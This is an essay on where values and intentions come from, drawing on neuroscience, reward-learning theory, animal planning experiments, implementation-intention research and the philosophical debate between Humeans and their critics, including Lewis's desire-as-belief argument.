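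Amir and colleagues define a goal as a ranking of patterns of experience. Patterns with the same rank belong to the same "telic state". For example, a hungry rat can group together all the ways of moving through a maze that are equally likely to lead to food. When it becomes thirsty, it has to group them differently. The idea comes partly from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who argued that objects belong to a category such as "cup" because they serve the same purpose, not because they share some underlying nature.

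Brain studies provide some support. Cells in the hippocampus that respond to an animal's location represent goal locations more heavily than other places. The related grid cells, which researchers once thought provided fixed coordinates, also adapt to the animal's current goal. These findings show that goals influence the brain's maps, but the brain could still have a neutral description of the world that goals merely adjust. Amir and colleagues call their more specific predictions about the brain speculative.

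If they are right, a value could help maintain itself. When a carpenter looks at a table, she sees how someone joined the legs to the top, while her friend sees somewhere to put a cup. So she comes across far more reasons to think about carpentry than he or she does. But this assumes she already cares about carpentry. Amir and colleagues regard the origin of goals as a fundamental problem, and argue that it is circular to explain the choice of a goal by its value.

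### Learning values from other people

Other people could supply the missing goals. A child may learn to value honesty the way the mouse learned to value the sound, because telling the truth brings praise and lying brings trouble. She may also adopt a goal from someone she looks up to, without being rewarded for each honest act. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to work out how to make brain-like AI safe, relies on such a motive in *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions* (revised July 2026). He explains obedience under hypnosis as a form of the ordinary willingness to follow someone we admire and trust.

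Campolo suggests that concern for others grows out of our own pleasures and pains. People first learn to sort things into what is good and what is bad for them. Empathy, generalisation and reflection then lead them to the idea of what is good or bad for other people.

These suggestions imply different behaviour. If a child values honesty only because it brings approval, she should be willing to lie once she is certain that nobody will find out. If she has made honesty her own goal, or cares about the person she would deceive, she may still tell the truth. This test would be imperfect, because a child can imagine her mother's disapproval even when her mother is away. We also lack evidence on whether children who first adopt a value to win approval later hold it for its own sake.

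### From a first bite to a plan

Byrnes (last revised January 2026) explains in more detail how an innate reaction becomes a motive for planning. He divides the brain into a part that learns during life, which includes the cortex, and a "steering" part, the hypothalamus and brainstem, which contains innate circuits. The cortex builds a model of the world mainly by predicting sensory input. This learning does not require reward, so a person can know a great deal about a cake without wanting any.

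The brain also learns to predict its own innate reactions from what the person is thinking. Some of these predictions concern salivation or hormones, and another concerns valence. In Byrnes's theory, positive valence tends to make a thought persist, and negative valence tends to make it give way to others.

Byrnes illustrates this with prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake he imagines first tasting two years ago. Before the first bite, he might have said it would be delicious, but his brain was predicting only a mild reaction. The taste signals went to his cortex and to his brainstem, where innate circuits responded strongly. The steering part then corrected the predictions, so the thought of eating prinsesstårta now has positive valence.

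He still has to go from liking the thought of cake to getting some. Thoughts about cake can get progressively closer to eating it, from idle musing to a possible plan, a decision, and finally lifting the fork. Byrnes thinks that people learn very early in life that musing often comes before planning, and that planning often comes before getting what they want. Valence therefore increases with each step towards eating the cake. Because the brain favours thoughts with higher valence, musing tends to lead to a plan, and the plan to a call to the bakery.

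One reader objected that a vivid fantasy about the cake seems to bring eating to mind more strongly than looking for a cash machine does, although looking for a cash machine is more likely to lead to eating the cake. Byrnes revised the account and no longer commits to a particular signal that makes a plan seem more real than a fantasy. He argues that the brain must have such a signal, since people can tell plans from fantasies, and that the brain can learn to give plans a higher valence. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't explain the mechanism by which wanting becomes planning.

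In this account, values can also compete with bodily states. Suppose a woman feels sick but has to order a cake for next week. Thinking about the order reminds her of eating, so her innate circuits react against the idea. She may order the cake anyway because she also thinks of herself as someone who plans ahead, and that thought has positive valence. Her self-image can therefore motivate her, although Byrnes holds that all human motives ultimately depend on innate circuits.

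In *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions*, Byrnes applies this to the desires for honour and integrity. He claims that they depend on cells in the hypothalamus that work in fundamentally the same way as those that respond to the hunger hormone ghrelin, and are probably only a centimetre or two away from them. Yet he accepts elsewhere that nobody has worked out the innate circuits behind social motives such as altruism and the desire for status, so his claim about honour is a conjecture. The cake example is more convincing, partly because taste does trigger innate reactions.

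### What reward strengthens

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) gives a different account. It is mainly about artificial learners, but it illustrates its argument with a person who goes out for pizza with friends. The taste of the pizza triggers reward in the brain. The reward strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it, such as "it'll be fun to see my friends", "the pizza shop is near here" and the decision to take a bite, making them more likely in similar situations.

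Because none of these thoughts is about reward, on Turner's account the person learns to pursue pizza and time with friends, but not necessarily reward itself. If she had gone out thinking "this pizza will activate my reward circuits", the same process could have made her care more about reward.

One objection is that a learner who consistently receives reward should eventually realise this and pursue reward itself. Turner replies that many other things accompany reward too. If an agent is rewarded whenever it puts away rubbish in a blue room, its training could equally make it pursue blue walls, but hardly anyone expects that. This reply shows that pursuing reward is not inevitable, but it is weaker if the agent learns many different tasks in different places, because reward may then be one of the few things the tasks have in common. Turner acknowledges that varied training could strengthen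 thoughts about reward.

The account offers an explanation of why people rarely want to wirehead, or stimulate their own reward system directly. A woman whose past rewards have made her love her dog can foresee that she would stop looking after it if she spent her days pressing a button for reward, so she doesn't press it. Turner grants that people also care somewhat about their experiences. He thinks most would rather have the pleasure of pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure, unless they really needed the calories.

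Turner added in 2023 that his essay addresses learners that have no model of what their actions lead to. This makes it harder to apply to people, who also plan. Turner and Quintin Pope extended the idea to human values in their shard theory, which holds that experience creates many separate influences on behaviour, each active in certain contexts. A baby who enjoys juice, for example, first learns to grab a nearby pouch and later to go looking for one. *shard theory is it true for humans*, an essay that compares the theory with psychology and neuroscience, finds that the theory's emphasis on context fits what we know about conditioning, but that it leaves out top-down influences. These may let values spread beyond the situations where people learned them, as when a person who values honesty applies it to a tax form the first time she sees one.

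### Are people reinforcement learners?

Campolo agrees with Turner that people do not simply maximise reward, but thinks Turner is wrong to treat them as reinforcement learners. In Campolo's view, reinforcement learning is about maximising reward, and by itself is a poor model of people. People decline to wirehead because their judgements about what is worth doing compete with their other drives.

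Part of this disagreement is about the meaning of "reinforcement learning", which can refer either to a process in which reward changes later behaviour or to an ideal agent that obtains as much reward as possible. Turner thinks people learn by this process, and Campolo denies that people are such agents. Both claims could be true. The remaining dispute is whether learning from reward is enough to explain how people come to judge things worth doing.

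Evidence about wireheading does little to settle the question. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would work for electrical stimulation of certain brain areas. Turner would expect this, since the stimulation strengthened whatever the rats had just done, but an agent that maximised reward would work for it too. People who have only read about such stimulation rarely seek it out, which counts against the idea that people maximise reward but fits Turner's explanation and Campolo's equally well.

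The rats that needed salt are more informative, because no past reward could have drawn them to the salt lever. Byrnes can explain their attraction to the lever more easily than Turner can, because innate circuits could respond differently to the expectation of salt when the body needs it. People can also change what they want before any new reward arrives. In an example from de Font-Reaulx, someone wants a doughnut less after reading that it contains 600 calories.

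de Font-Reaulx proposes that reward signals are evidence about value, much as signals from the eye are evidence about distance. The mind estimates how valuable things are and pursues what it estimates to be valuable, not the signals. Reading the label can therefore revise the estimate without a bite of doughnut. Stimulating the reward system would be like creating an optical illusion, which a person can disregard once she knows the cause. Sometimes the evidence is systematically misleading. If what matters is healthy eating and the signal responds to sugar, more experience will not correct the estimate.

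According to de Font-Reaulx, we can speak of evidence about value even if there are no facts about what is valuable, because the mind only has to represent such a quantity and be moved by it. Similarly, we could explain the behaviour of a man who devotes his life to holiness even if nothing is holy. I find de Font-Reaulx's account the most natural explanation of the doughnut case, but Byrnes could also explain it by saying that the calorie count brings to mind an unpleasant thought. Telling the two theories apart by experiment would require a more precise version of each.

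The evidence supports Campolo's claim that reward learning cannot explain human motivation by itself, but it does not justify leaving it out, because the starlings' preferences and the value of cues for food and water depend on past rewards. It is much less clear how far reward learning explains why people value honesty, since nearly all the detailed experiments concern food, drink or money.

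## How can a decision made now govern action later?

Suppose a woman who values healthy food writes a shopping list after lunch, when she is full. She puts down lentils, bread and apples, and decides against crisps. When she reaches the supermarket at six o'clock, she is very hungry and would much rather have crisps than lentil soup. If she sticks to the list anyway, she acts on the decision she made after lunch rather than on her strongest desire at six.

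Following the list differs from model-based control, because she doesn't have to work out again in the shop what each purchase would lead to.

### What an intention adds to a desire

The American philosopher Michael Bratman set out the best-known theory of such decisions in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), and computer scientists later designed software agents around it. In his account, people have limited time to think and need to coordinate with others and with themselves on other days, so they decide some things early and leave the details for later. The woman decides to make lentil soup before thinking about which shop to go to.

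On this theory, once she intends to make soup, she treats dinner as decided for the rest of the afternoon and won't reopen the matter unless something prompts her to. The intention also means she has to work out how to get lentils by the evening. It rules out conflicting options too, so if a friend suggests a restaurant at seven, she has to decline or change her plan.

A desire for soup, even together with a belief that the supermarket sells lentils, constrains a person less than an intention to make soup does. She can want soup and also want to eat out that evening, knowing that she can't do both, without being irrational, but it would be irrational to intend both. Wanting soup doesn't commit her to finding the means either, since people want many things they take no steps to get. And her desire will affect what she buys at six only if she still has it then and it is stronger than competing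 desires.

Some philosophers, including Robert Audi, have answered that to intend to do something is to want it most and expect to do it. This would explain part of her behaviour, because a woman who expects to be eating soup at seven has little reason to think about restaurants. But people also have to decide between things they want equally. Suppose two supermarkets are equally good, and she picks the one by the station. She then plans her walk home around it and tells her flatmate to meet her there, though she never wanted to go there more than to the other shop. Audi's defenders could say that she prefers it once her flatmate is waiting, but she made that arrangement because she had already decided. Expecting to do something is also different from deciding to do it, since she may want to sleep late on Sunday and confidently expect to without having decided to.

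### Is it rational to stick to the list?

Bratman raised an objection to his own theory. If the woman would still choose lentils after thinking about dinner again at six, she could have left the decision until then, and the list was a waste of effort. If she would choose something else, following the list seems irrational, because she would be doing what looks worse to her at that point merely because she once decided to.

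Bratman argues that an intention can resist reconsideration without being irrevocable. Reopening a question takes time, invites mistakes and upsets whatever else depends on the answer. It is therefore sensible to tend to keep a decision through minor changes and reconsider it when something important changes. A shopper who has decided to buy lentils for dinner should think again if the shop has none, but not if they cost a few pence more than she expected. This tendency will sometimes lead her to buy something that she would have rejected on reflection. Bratman thinks she can still be rational in those cases, because she would do worse overall if she rethought dinner in every aisle. He denies, though, that deciding to do something is itself a reason to do it, because people could then make a foolish act reasonable just by deciding on it.

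This works well for the price of lentils but less well for crisps. At the crisps shelf, hunger has already made her reconsider, and she has concluded that she would rather have crisps. It is hard to see why the general usefulness of sticking to plans should matter to her now. People face the same difficulty when they defend keeping a moral rule because it is usually beneficial, even when they can see that breaking it this once would do more good.

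In a later essay, *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1998), Bratman addressed such cases by appealing to regret. The woman can expect to be sorry at bedtime if she buys crisps and glad if she sticks to the list. He thinks this can make it rational to keep to the plan even though she ranks crisps higher at six.

The essay contrasts temptation with a puzzle invented by Gregory Kavka. A billionaire offers someone a fortune if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make her ill for a day, but she will be paid in the morning for having the intention, whether or not she later drinks the toxin. By the afternoon, drinking it would gain her nothing and she would regret it. So on Bratman's view she should not go through with the plan, even though having it was useful.

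The appeal to regret separates the two cases, but it depends on the woman caring at six about how she will feel at bedtime. Bratman thinks people who plan care about this because they see themselves as carrying out projects that last longer than a moment. That is probably true of most people. On this account, someone who did not care about her later regret would have no reason to leave the crisps on the shelf.

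### Can an animal provide for a need it does not feel?

The woman wasn't hungry when she wrote her list. According to the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, only humans can act, as she did, for a need that they will have later but don't have now. The hypothesis is consistent with a rat planning a route to food when it is already hungry. It is also consistent with squirrels burying nuts and birds flying south, provided that they act from instinct or in response to a current need.

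The hypothesis is therefore harder to test than it looks, because an ape that saves a tool to get a treat the next day may already want the treat. An experimenter has to find an action that serves only a later need, and then show that the animal didn't simply learn it from repeated rewards.

In 2007, Caroline Raby, Nicola Clayton and colleagues tested planning in western scrub-jays, North American birds of the crow family that hide food and return for it. The jays spent alternate mornings in two compartments, one where they got breakfast and one where they got nothing. Until the test, their food was powdered, so they couldn't store any. Then one evening the researchers gave them whole pine nuts and let them into both compartments. The jays hid more nuts in the compartment where they had gone without breakfast.

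In a second experiment, one compartment always provided peanuts for breakfast and the other always provided dog kibble. Live Science's *Birds, Like Humans, Can Plan Ahead* reports that when the jays could store both foods, they put each in the compartment that didn't provide it. Clayton told Live Science that the birds were guarding against shortages and trying to vary their future diet.

The researchers looked at where the jays stored food the first time they had the chance, so no earlier reward for storing it there could explain the result. But Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis, psychologists who have defended the human-only view, argued that the experiments did not rule out present hunger. A jay that is hungry in the evening doesn't have to imagine a future need to care about food. The jays might also have followed a simple, useful rule, such as storing food wherever it has been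 scarce, without thinking about the future.

In another 2007 experiment, Sérgio Correia, Anthony Dickinson and Clayton tested whether present hunger determines which food jays store. Before storing food, each jay ate its fill of one of two foods, which left it wanting the other more. Before getting its stores back, it ate its fill of either the same food or the other one. Jays given the other food would then want the food they had been tired of when storing. At first these jays stored whatever they currently wanted, but on later trials they stored more of the food they had just eaten their fill of.

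Lucy Cheke and Clayton found something similar in Eurasian jays in 2012. The birds stored food in two trays and got the trays back at different times. Before getting each tray back, they ate their fill of a different food. They began to store in each tray the food they would want when that tray returned.

Present appetite can't explain these results, because the jays were storing food they didn't currently want, but learning might. The birds changed what they stored only after they had recovered some of it, so finding the right food could have strengthened the habit of storing it. Defenders of planning can object that reward normally has little effect on an action performed so long before, but Johanni Brea, Clayton and Wulfram Gerstner showed in 2023 that this type of learning could be enough. Their computer model includes hunger, a memory for where things are, and a tendency to repeat storing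 and searching that turned out well. It could account for 28 experiments on food-storing birds without including any ability to imagine the future.

In 2021, another group that included Clayton, led by Piero Amodio, tested Eurasian jays in a setup where planning and the scarcity rule predicted different patterns of storing food. The jays fitted neither prediction. They spread their food about evenly across the available places, which also casts some doubt on whether the 2007 breakfast result would hold in other species.

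National Geographic's *Bird-brained jays can plan for the future* notes that nobody can ask the jays what they are thinking. The experiments make it hard to argue that animals always act on their current appetite, but they are much weaker evidence that a jay thinks about being hungry tomorrow. In Raby's test, the birds had not previously been rewarded for the choice, but present hunger could have influenced it. Correia's test excluded present appetite but gave the birds a chance to learn. Storing food may also be a special case, because jays have a strong innate urge to do it and will even hide stones when they have no food.

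### Choosing a snack a week ahead

People can think about being hungry tomorrow, but they aren't very good at setting aside how they feel today. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered free snacks to 200 people at their workplaces in Amsterdam. Each person chose from apples, bananas, crisps, coated nuts and two kinds of chocolate bar for delivery a week later, knowing what time of day the snack would arrive. Half chose just after lunch, when they were probably full, and half chose late in the afternoon, when they were probably hungry. In each half, 50 people were promised delivery after lunch and 50 late in the afternoon.

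Like the woman, some people chose a snack after lunch for a late afternoon. About 55% of them asked for something unhealthy, compared with 78% of those who were already hungry when they chose for the same time of day. Among people who would get their snack after lunch, 26% of those who were full when they chose asked for something unhealthy, compared with just over 40% of those who were hungry. This resembles buying too much food when shopping on an empty stomach.

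So people considered how hungry they would be when they ate the snack a week later, but their current hunger also influenced their choice, even though it was irrelevant. Read and van Leeuwen call this an empathy gap, because failing to imagine oneself in a different state is like failing to imagine how someone else feels. The gap was about the same size whether hungry people were choosing for a time when they would be full or full people were choosing for a time when they would be hungry.

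The experiment used time of day as a stand-in for hunger, which it did not measure. A preference for fruit after lunch can't be the whole explanation for the results, since the time of the first choice mattered even when the delivery time was the same. A more serious problem is that people's choices may not show what they expect to want. Someone who is full and orders an apple for next Thursday afternoon may know that she will want chocolate then and hope to make herself eat the apple. Asking people what they expected to want, as well as what they chose, would have helped to distinguish a failure to imagine their later wants from an attempt at self-control.

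In *Hunger shifts attention and attribute weighting in dietary choice*, March and Gluth (2024) tracked people's eyes as they chose between foods and found that hungry people gave more weight to taste, relative to health, than full people did. This suggests that hunger changes how the woman compares crisps with apples, as well as how much food she wants.

### Changing one's mind at the last minute

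When Read and van Leeuwen came back a week later, they let everyone choose again. Among people who had ordered fruit, 82% of those who were hungry at delivery now took something unhealthy, as did between 62% and 69% of those who had just had lunch. Hardly anyone switched from an unhealthy snack to fruit.

Poor imagination is not enough to explain these changes. Some people chose while hungry for a later time when they would also be hungry, so they could predict what they would want from their present appetite. Yet 9 of the 11 in that group who had ordered fruit changed their minds. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to a smoker who promises to quit after one last cigarette. He knows exactly how much he wants to smoke, but he would rather demand self-control from himself tomorrow than today.

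They explain the reversal with a standard model from economics, in which people give extra weight to whatever happens immediately. In their example, a healthy option brings 25 units of benefit straight away and 200 later, and an unhealthy one brings 100 straight away and 100 later. Suppose that anything later counts for half. If the person is about to eat, the two options are worth:

healthy: 25 + 0.5 × 200 = 125

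unhealthy: 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 150

She takes the unhealthy one. If she is choosing for next week, all the benefits are in the future, so all of them count for half:

healthy: 0.5 × (25 + 200) = 112.5

unhealthy: 0.5 × (100 + 100) = 100

Now she chooses the healthy one. She has learned nothing new about either snack, and the only difference is how soon she will eat it.

The model shows why a list written in advance might be wiser than a choice made in the shop, but it doesn't include anything like an intention in Bratman's sense, which would give the earlier decision weight later. Intentions also had little chance to work in the experiment. Many people said they ought to take the snack they had originally chosen, but the researchers told them they could have any snack they liked.

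Read and van Leeuwen nevertheless suspect that the first choice had some influence. Among people who were hungry at delivery, those who had also been hungry when they ordered chose less fruit in advance and ended up with less fruit than those who had ordered when full. The difference in final choices was tiny. By the paper's figures, about 46 of the 50 who had ordered when hungry took an unhealthy snack, compared with about 44 of the 50 who had ordered when full. Among people who had just had lunch at delivery, the numbers were about 41 for those who had ordered when hungry and 35 for those who had ordered when full. The researchers noticed this pattern after the fact and treated it as a subject for further research.

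### How often people do what they intend

Psychologists usually measure intentions by asking people how strongly they agree with statements such as "I intend to exercise twice this week", and then checking what they do. Paschal Sheeran's review covering 422 studies, cited in Prestwich (2015), found that intentions explain 28% of the variance in behaviour. This corresponds to a correlation of 0.53, which is high for psychology. Prestwich also describes how tempting alternatives can keep people from acting on their intentions.

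A correlation between intention and action can make intentions look more powerful than they are. Someone who has exercised every week for years will say that she intends to exercise, and she will, but her habit could be responsible for both. Many of the people whose actions match their intentions are also people who didn't intend to act and didn't. Most mismatches occur because people intend to act and then fail to. In a 2013 meta-analysis, Ryan Rhodes and Gert-Jan de Bruijn found that only about half of those who intended to be physically active followed through.

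Experiments that change people's intentions are a better test of whether intentions cause behaviour. Thomas Webb and Sheeran reviewed 47 of them in 2006, expressing the results as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by how much individuals typically vary. On average, the experiments changed intentions by 0.66 and behaviour by 0.36. So strengthening an intention seems to change what people do, but the change in behaviour is much smaller than the change in intention.

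These studies may understate what an intention in Bratman's sense can do. Someone who ticks "strongly agree" next to "I intend to eat more fruit" might be expressing a hope, and need not have thought about where they will get the fruit. The woman with the list has already done more planning than that.

### Deciding what to do when the moment comes

The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer suggested in the 1990s that people should decide in advance what will prompt them to act. He called this kind of if-then plan an implementation intention. For example, the woman could tell herself, "If I get to the crisps, I will go straight on to the apples." The plan should make her quicker to notice the crisps as her cue and to respond. It is a little like a habit, but she forms it by deciding once rather than by practising.

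*Implementation Intentions*, Chou's guide for product designers, describes some evidence for this explanation. In experiments from 2001, people with an if-then plan responded faster to their cue even while doing a demanding task, and their performance on that task did not suffer. In a 2008 study, dieters who had planned how to respond to cravings for junk food cut down on snacks more than dieters who had only the goal.

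An early review by Gollwitzer and Sheeran, *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (2006), covered 94 tests of if-then plans and found an average effect on goal achievement of *d* = 0.65. With an effect of that size, the average person with an if-then plan would do better than about 74% of people without one.

Sheeran, Olivia Listrom and Gollwitzer published a much larger meta-analysis in 2024, with 642 tests. The Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation Intentions* gives the average effect in that analysis as 0.36, but this includes effects on thoughts and feelings. The average for behaviour alone was 0.27, which would put the average planner ahead of about 61% of non-planners. Plans seem to work better in a true if-then format. According to Chou, the effect was 0.43 for these plans and 0.29 for simple schedules, and it was larger when people had rehearsed the plan at least once.

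Even these smaller figures may be too high, because researchers and journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. The meta-analysis found strong signs of this bias and corrected for it in two ways. The trim-and-fill method uses the lopsided pattern of published results to estimate which studies are missing, then adds them. It left the overall effect almost unchanged at 0.35. Robust Bayesian meta-analysis averages over many statistical models, including some in which if-then plans have no effect. It reduced the effect to 0.15, with a plausible range from 0.08 to 0.22.

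Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* argues that the Bayesian method overcorrects real effects, because its starting assumptions pull the estimate towards zero and the weight it gives to the possibility of no effect lowers it further. Trim-and-fill often corrects too little, so the true average probably lies between the two estimates. Both combine behaviour with other outcomes, and behaviour had a smaller effect to begin with.

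Outside the laboratory, how much a plan helps depends on the case. As The Behavioral Scientist recounts, Sheeran and Sheina Orbell asked some of the 114 women in a study at an English medical practice to write down when, where and how they would book a cervical screening. Of the women asked to do this, 92% attended within three months, compared with 69% of the others. Both groups were already keen to go, and only half of the women sent questionnaires returned them.

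A far larger trial, by David Nickerson and Todd Rogers, involved 287,228 registered Democrats before the 2008 Pennsylvania primary. Callers asked some of them what time they would vote, where they would be coming from and what they would be doing beforehand. Turnout was 43.8% among people assigned to these calls and 42.9% among people who got no call. Many people assigned to a call never answered, and the researchers estimated that the calls raised turnout by 4.1 percentage points among those they reached. The estimate was 9.1 points in households with one eligible voter, but they found no significant effect in households with more than one. Perhaps people who live with other voters have already talked about when they will vote.

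Chou notes that if-then plans do nothing for people who are only weakly committed to their goal. Such a plan also needs a cue that the person will recognise. "If I'm tempted" is a poor cue for a woman who thinks of the crisps as dinner, rather than as a temptation, by the time she reaches the shelf.

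## Can judging something good move a person who did not already want it?

A plan for resisting crisps helps only someone who is already committed to eating well, so something else must produce that commitment. Suppose a woman who has always eaten meat reads about how farmers keep pigs, concludes that eating meat is wrong, and stops. Her new judgement seems to have given her a new aim, which Campolo says judgements of value can do. But perhaps she already wanted animals not to suffer, and has only now learned that pigs suffer on the farms she read about.

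Philosophers who think that every action needs a desire are called Humeans, after David Hume, who wrote in the eighteenth century that reason is "the slave of the passions". Their opponents think that a judgement about what is good or right can move someone on its own.

### A desire behind every action

Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, gives the best-known modern argument for the Humean view. Someone who acts for a reason has a goal. Having a goal requires a state with the shopping list's direction of fit, and Smith thinks only desires have it, so anyone who acts for a reason has a desire. They must also believe that what they are doing is a way to get what they want (a means-end belief). On this account, the woman leaves the bacon because she wants to avoid harming animals and believes that refusing bacon is a way to do that.

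Law explains in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit* that Humeans apply this claim to knowledge as well as belief. On their view, even if the woman knows for certain that eating pigs is wrong, she will have no motive to stop unless she also has a suitable desire.

An obvious difficulty is that people often do what they think is right while wanting to do something else. *Desire as belief* (Lewis 1999, first published in 1988) gives the example of a philosophy department choosing between two job candidates. One is an affable old friend of yours, and the other is unpleasant but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for the better philosopher because you believe that this appointment would be good. Lewis, a Humean, answers that desires can be cold as well as warm, so you can want to hire the best candidate without feeling any enthusiasm for it. *Desire as belief II* (Lewis 2009,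 a reprint of his 1996 sequel) adds that Hume himself described some passions as calm. The woman could likewise love bacon and have only a cold desire to leave it alone.

This answer is fair, but it makes the Humean view less informative. If anything that moves a person counts as a cold desire, her judgement that meat is wrong might count as one too. *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), a reply to Smith, argues more generally that Smith overlooked the central issue between the two sides, and that his arguments would not settle it in the Humeans' favour.

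Smith does not claim that the woman wanted to spare animals before she changed her mind. As Stefánsson and Bradley (2016) point out in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, he allows that certain beliefs may rationally require certain desires. So if she is rational and comes to believe that eating meat is wrong, that belief may produce a desire not to eat it, which would then move her. Other Humeans rule this out by adding that reasoning can give someone a new desire only if it starts from a desire they already have. For the question of where values come from, this addition matters more than the claim that she has some desire when she refuses the bacon.

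The most convenient old desire would be a wish to do whatever is right, which almost everyone has to some extent and which could combine with any new moral belief. But Smith himself thought this explanation made good people look odd. The woman would care about sparing pigs only because it was right, much as an employee might wear a hard hat only because the rules require it. Most people who give up meat for ethical reasons seem to care about the animals too. A Humean could still say that the wish to do right moved her at first, and that she came to care about pigs later.

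### Being moved by a reason

Thomas Nagel challenged the Humean view in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). He separated desires that simply come over people, such as hunger, from desires people have for a reason. Lack of food causes hunger but is not the hungry person's reason for being hungry. But if she finds nothing appetising in the fridge, her hunger gives her a reason to want to go shopping. Nagel accepted that anyone who acts has a desire to do what she does. But he thought that in many cases we say she has the desire only because a reason has moved her, so the desire can't explain why the reason moved her.

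On Nagel's account, the woman does want to avoid bacon, but she has this desire because her judgement about pigs moved her. He thought looking after one's own future works the same way. Someone who buys food just after a large lunch isn't hungry, but she recognises that her later need is a reason to act now. A Humean would answer that she already wants to be comfortable tomorrow. This is probably true of most people, but Nagel would ask whether she could have that desire simply because she sees that tomorrow matters.

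John McDowell focused on how people see a situation. A considerate guest at a party notices that someone is shy and sees this as a reason to be gentle with him. According to McDowell, she doesn't need a separate desire to be gentle, and a guest who is unmoved does not see the situation in quite the same way. The woman might now see a plate of bacon as part of an animal that suffered, and this could be enough to put her off. But a slaughterhouse worker may know far more than she does about how the pig lived and died, and still enjoy eating bacon. McDowell would have to say that the worker is failing to see something, but it is hard to specify what, except by saying that he isn't moved.

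Scanlon explains one type of desire in terms of attention, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he takes the desires that lead to action to be judgements about what we have reason to do. On this account, the woman's desire to avoid meat is her judgement that the suffering of pigs is a reason not to eat them. This explains why she can defend her desire with arguments, and why she might lose it if she discovered that the reports about farms were false. Her craving for bacon would be a desire of the attention-directing type, which may persist whatever she concludes.

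Even ordinary reasoning about means might support the critics. Suppose the woman learns that cheesemakers use an enzyme from calves' stomachs to make Parmesan. If she wants not to contribute to the killing of animals, she will normally want to avoid Parmesan, and if she didn't, her friends could reasonably call her inconsistent. Some philosophers conclude that the end gives people a reason to pursue the means, and that they respond to this reason rather than simply being pushed by desire. But her response also fits the Humean view that being rational partly consists in a tendency to combine desires with beliefs in this way, with no need for an extra judgement about reasons.

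*Towards a Procedural Deontology* rejects the claim that every new desire comes from an earlier one. It argues that Humeans who keep tracing desires back to earlier ones will have to attribute some rather morbid and unlikely desires to people. This is a problem for the stricter Humeans but not for Smith, who accepts that a belief can give rise to a desire.

### Could one state be both a belief and a desire?

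*Towards a Procedural Deontology* defends the idea of "desiderative beliefs", which would both represent how things are and motivate people to act. Other philosophers call such states "besires". If the woman's judgement that eating meat is wrong were such a state, she would not need a separate desire to make her stop.

The usual objection relies on Smith's account of direction of fit, in which a belief tends to go away when perception contradicts it and a desire tends to persist, so one state could hardly do both. Sobel and Copp raise the worry that this test departs from the basic idea behind direction of fit, but a simpler answer is that the belief and the desire have different contents. The woman believes that eating meat is wrong, and she wants not to eat it. If she bites into a sausage roll at a party by mistake, she learns that she is eating meat. This gives her no evidence that eating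 meat is all right, but it disposes her to put the sausage roll down. So the same state could respond to evidence about ethics and also guide what she eats, much as the hen's call both describes and directs.

A more serious objection is that a person can keep a judgement after losing the motivation to act on it. Suppose the woman becomes depressed. She still says that eating meat is wrong, and gives the same arguments as before, but she can't bring herself to care and eats whatever is in front of her. If her judgement and her motivation were one state, she could not have lost one and kept the other. A defender could say that she used to have a besire and now has an ordinary belief that she expresses in the same words. But without independent evidence that her belief has changed, this only restates that she is no longer moved.

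Smith can describe her more simply. He thinks that someone who judges that she ought to do something is either motivated to do it or practically irrational, and that depression is one cause of this irrationality. Studies of whether ethics classes reduce meat-eating are unlikely to settle this dispute, because all these theories allow that some students will change what they eat and others won't.

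### Lewis's argument from probability

Lewis tried to refute his opponents' thesis of Desire as Belief using decision theory, which uses numbers to represent how strongly a rational person believes and wants things. The thesis holds that a rational person wants something exactly as much as she believes that it would be good. If she is 70% sure that something would be good, her desire for it has a strength of 0.7. For simplicity, the thesis treats everything as either good or not, and measures desires on a scale from 0 to 1.

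Suppose the woman thinks there is a probability of 0.5 that her brother will give up meat. He has health problems, so she is unsure whether it would be good if he did, and gives this a probability of 0.5 too. She regards the two questions as independent, so she gives each of the four combinations a probability of 1/4.

A friend who knows both answers then tells her that at least one of them is yes. This rules out one combination, and the other three remain equally likely:

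| Combination | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| He gives up meat, and that is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| He gives up meat, and that is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| He keeps eating meat, but giving up would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| He keeps eating meat, and giving up would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |

The probability that it would be good for him to give up meat is now 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. To find this probability *given* that he gives it up, she considers only the first two rows, which are equally likely, so the answer is 1/2.

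The difference between 2/3 and 1/2 is a problem because Lewis also assumes that learning that something is true should not change how much a rational person wants it. Bradley and List (2009) call this the invariance requirement in *Desire-as-belief revisited*. When the woman asks herself how good it would be for her brother to give up meat, she already has to imagine that he does, so finding out that he has should not change her answer.

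Imagine that she does find out. According to Desire as Belief, the strength of her desire must now be 1/2, because that is how likely she thinks it is that his giving up is good. According to invariance, her desire must be as strong as it was a moment ago, when Desire as Belief put it at 2/3. So the two assumptions together require

probability that it is good, given that he does it = probability that it is good

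Both sides of the equality were 1/2 before the friend spoke. Afterwards they differ, although the woman has revised her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, explains that learning "this is true or it is good" will upset the equality even for someone who satisfied it before. Lewis thought it more reasonable to give up Desire as Belief than the standard rule for learning from evidence. Hájek and Pettit (2004) write in *Desire Beyond Belief* that someone who kept the thesis could not change her mind by the standard rules.

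### Ways out of the argument

Bradley and List reject invariance for cases like the brother's. After the friend's hint, the two questions are no longer independent. If the woman now learns that her brother has given up meat, that explains the hint, and she has less reason to think that giving up was good, so her desire should weaken. Bradley and List also show that the thesis and invariance are consistent as long as facts about what happens and facts about what is good remain independent. They remain independent if the person learns only plain facts, such as what her brother had for lunch, but not after the friend's hint, which mixes the two kinds of fact. In their view, Lewis's argument works only when one of its premises is implausible.

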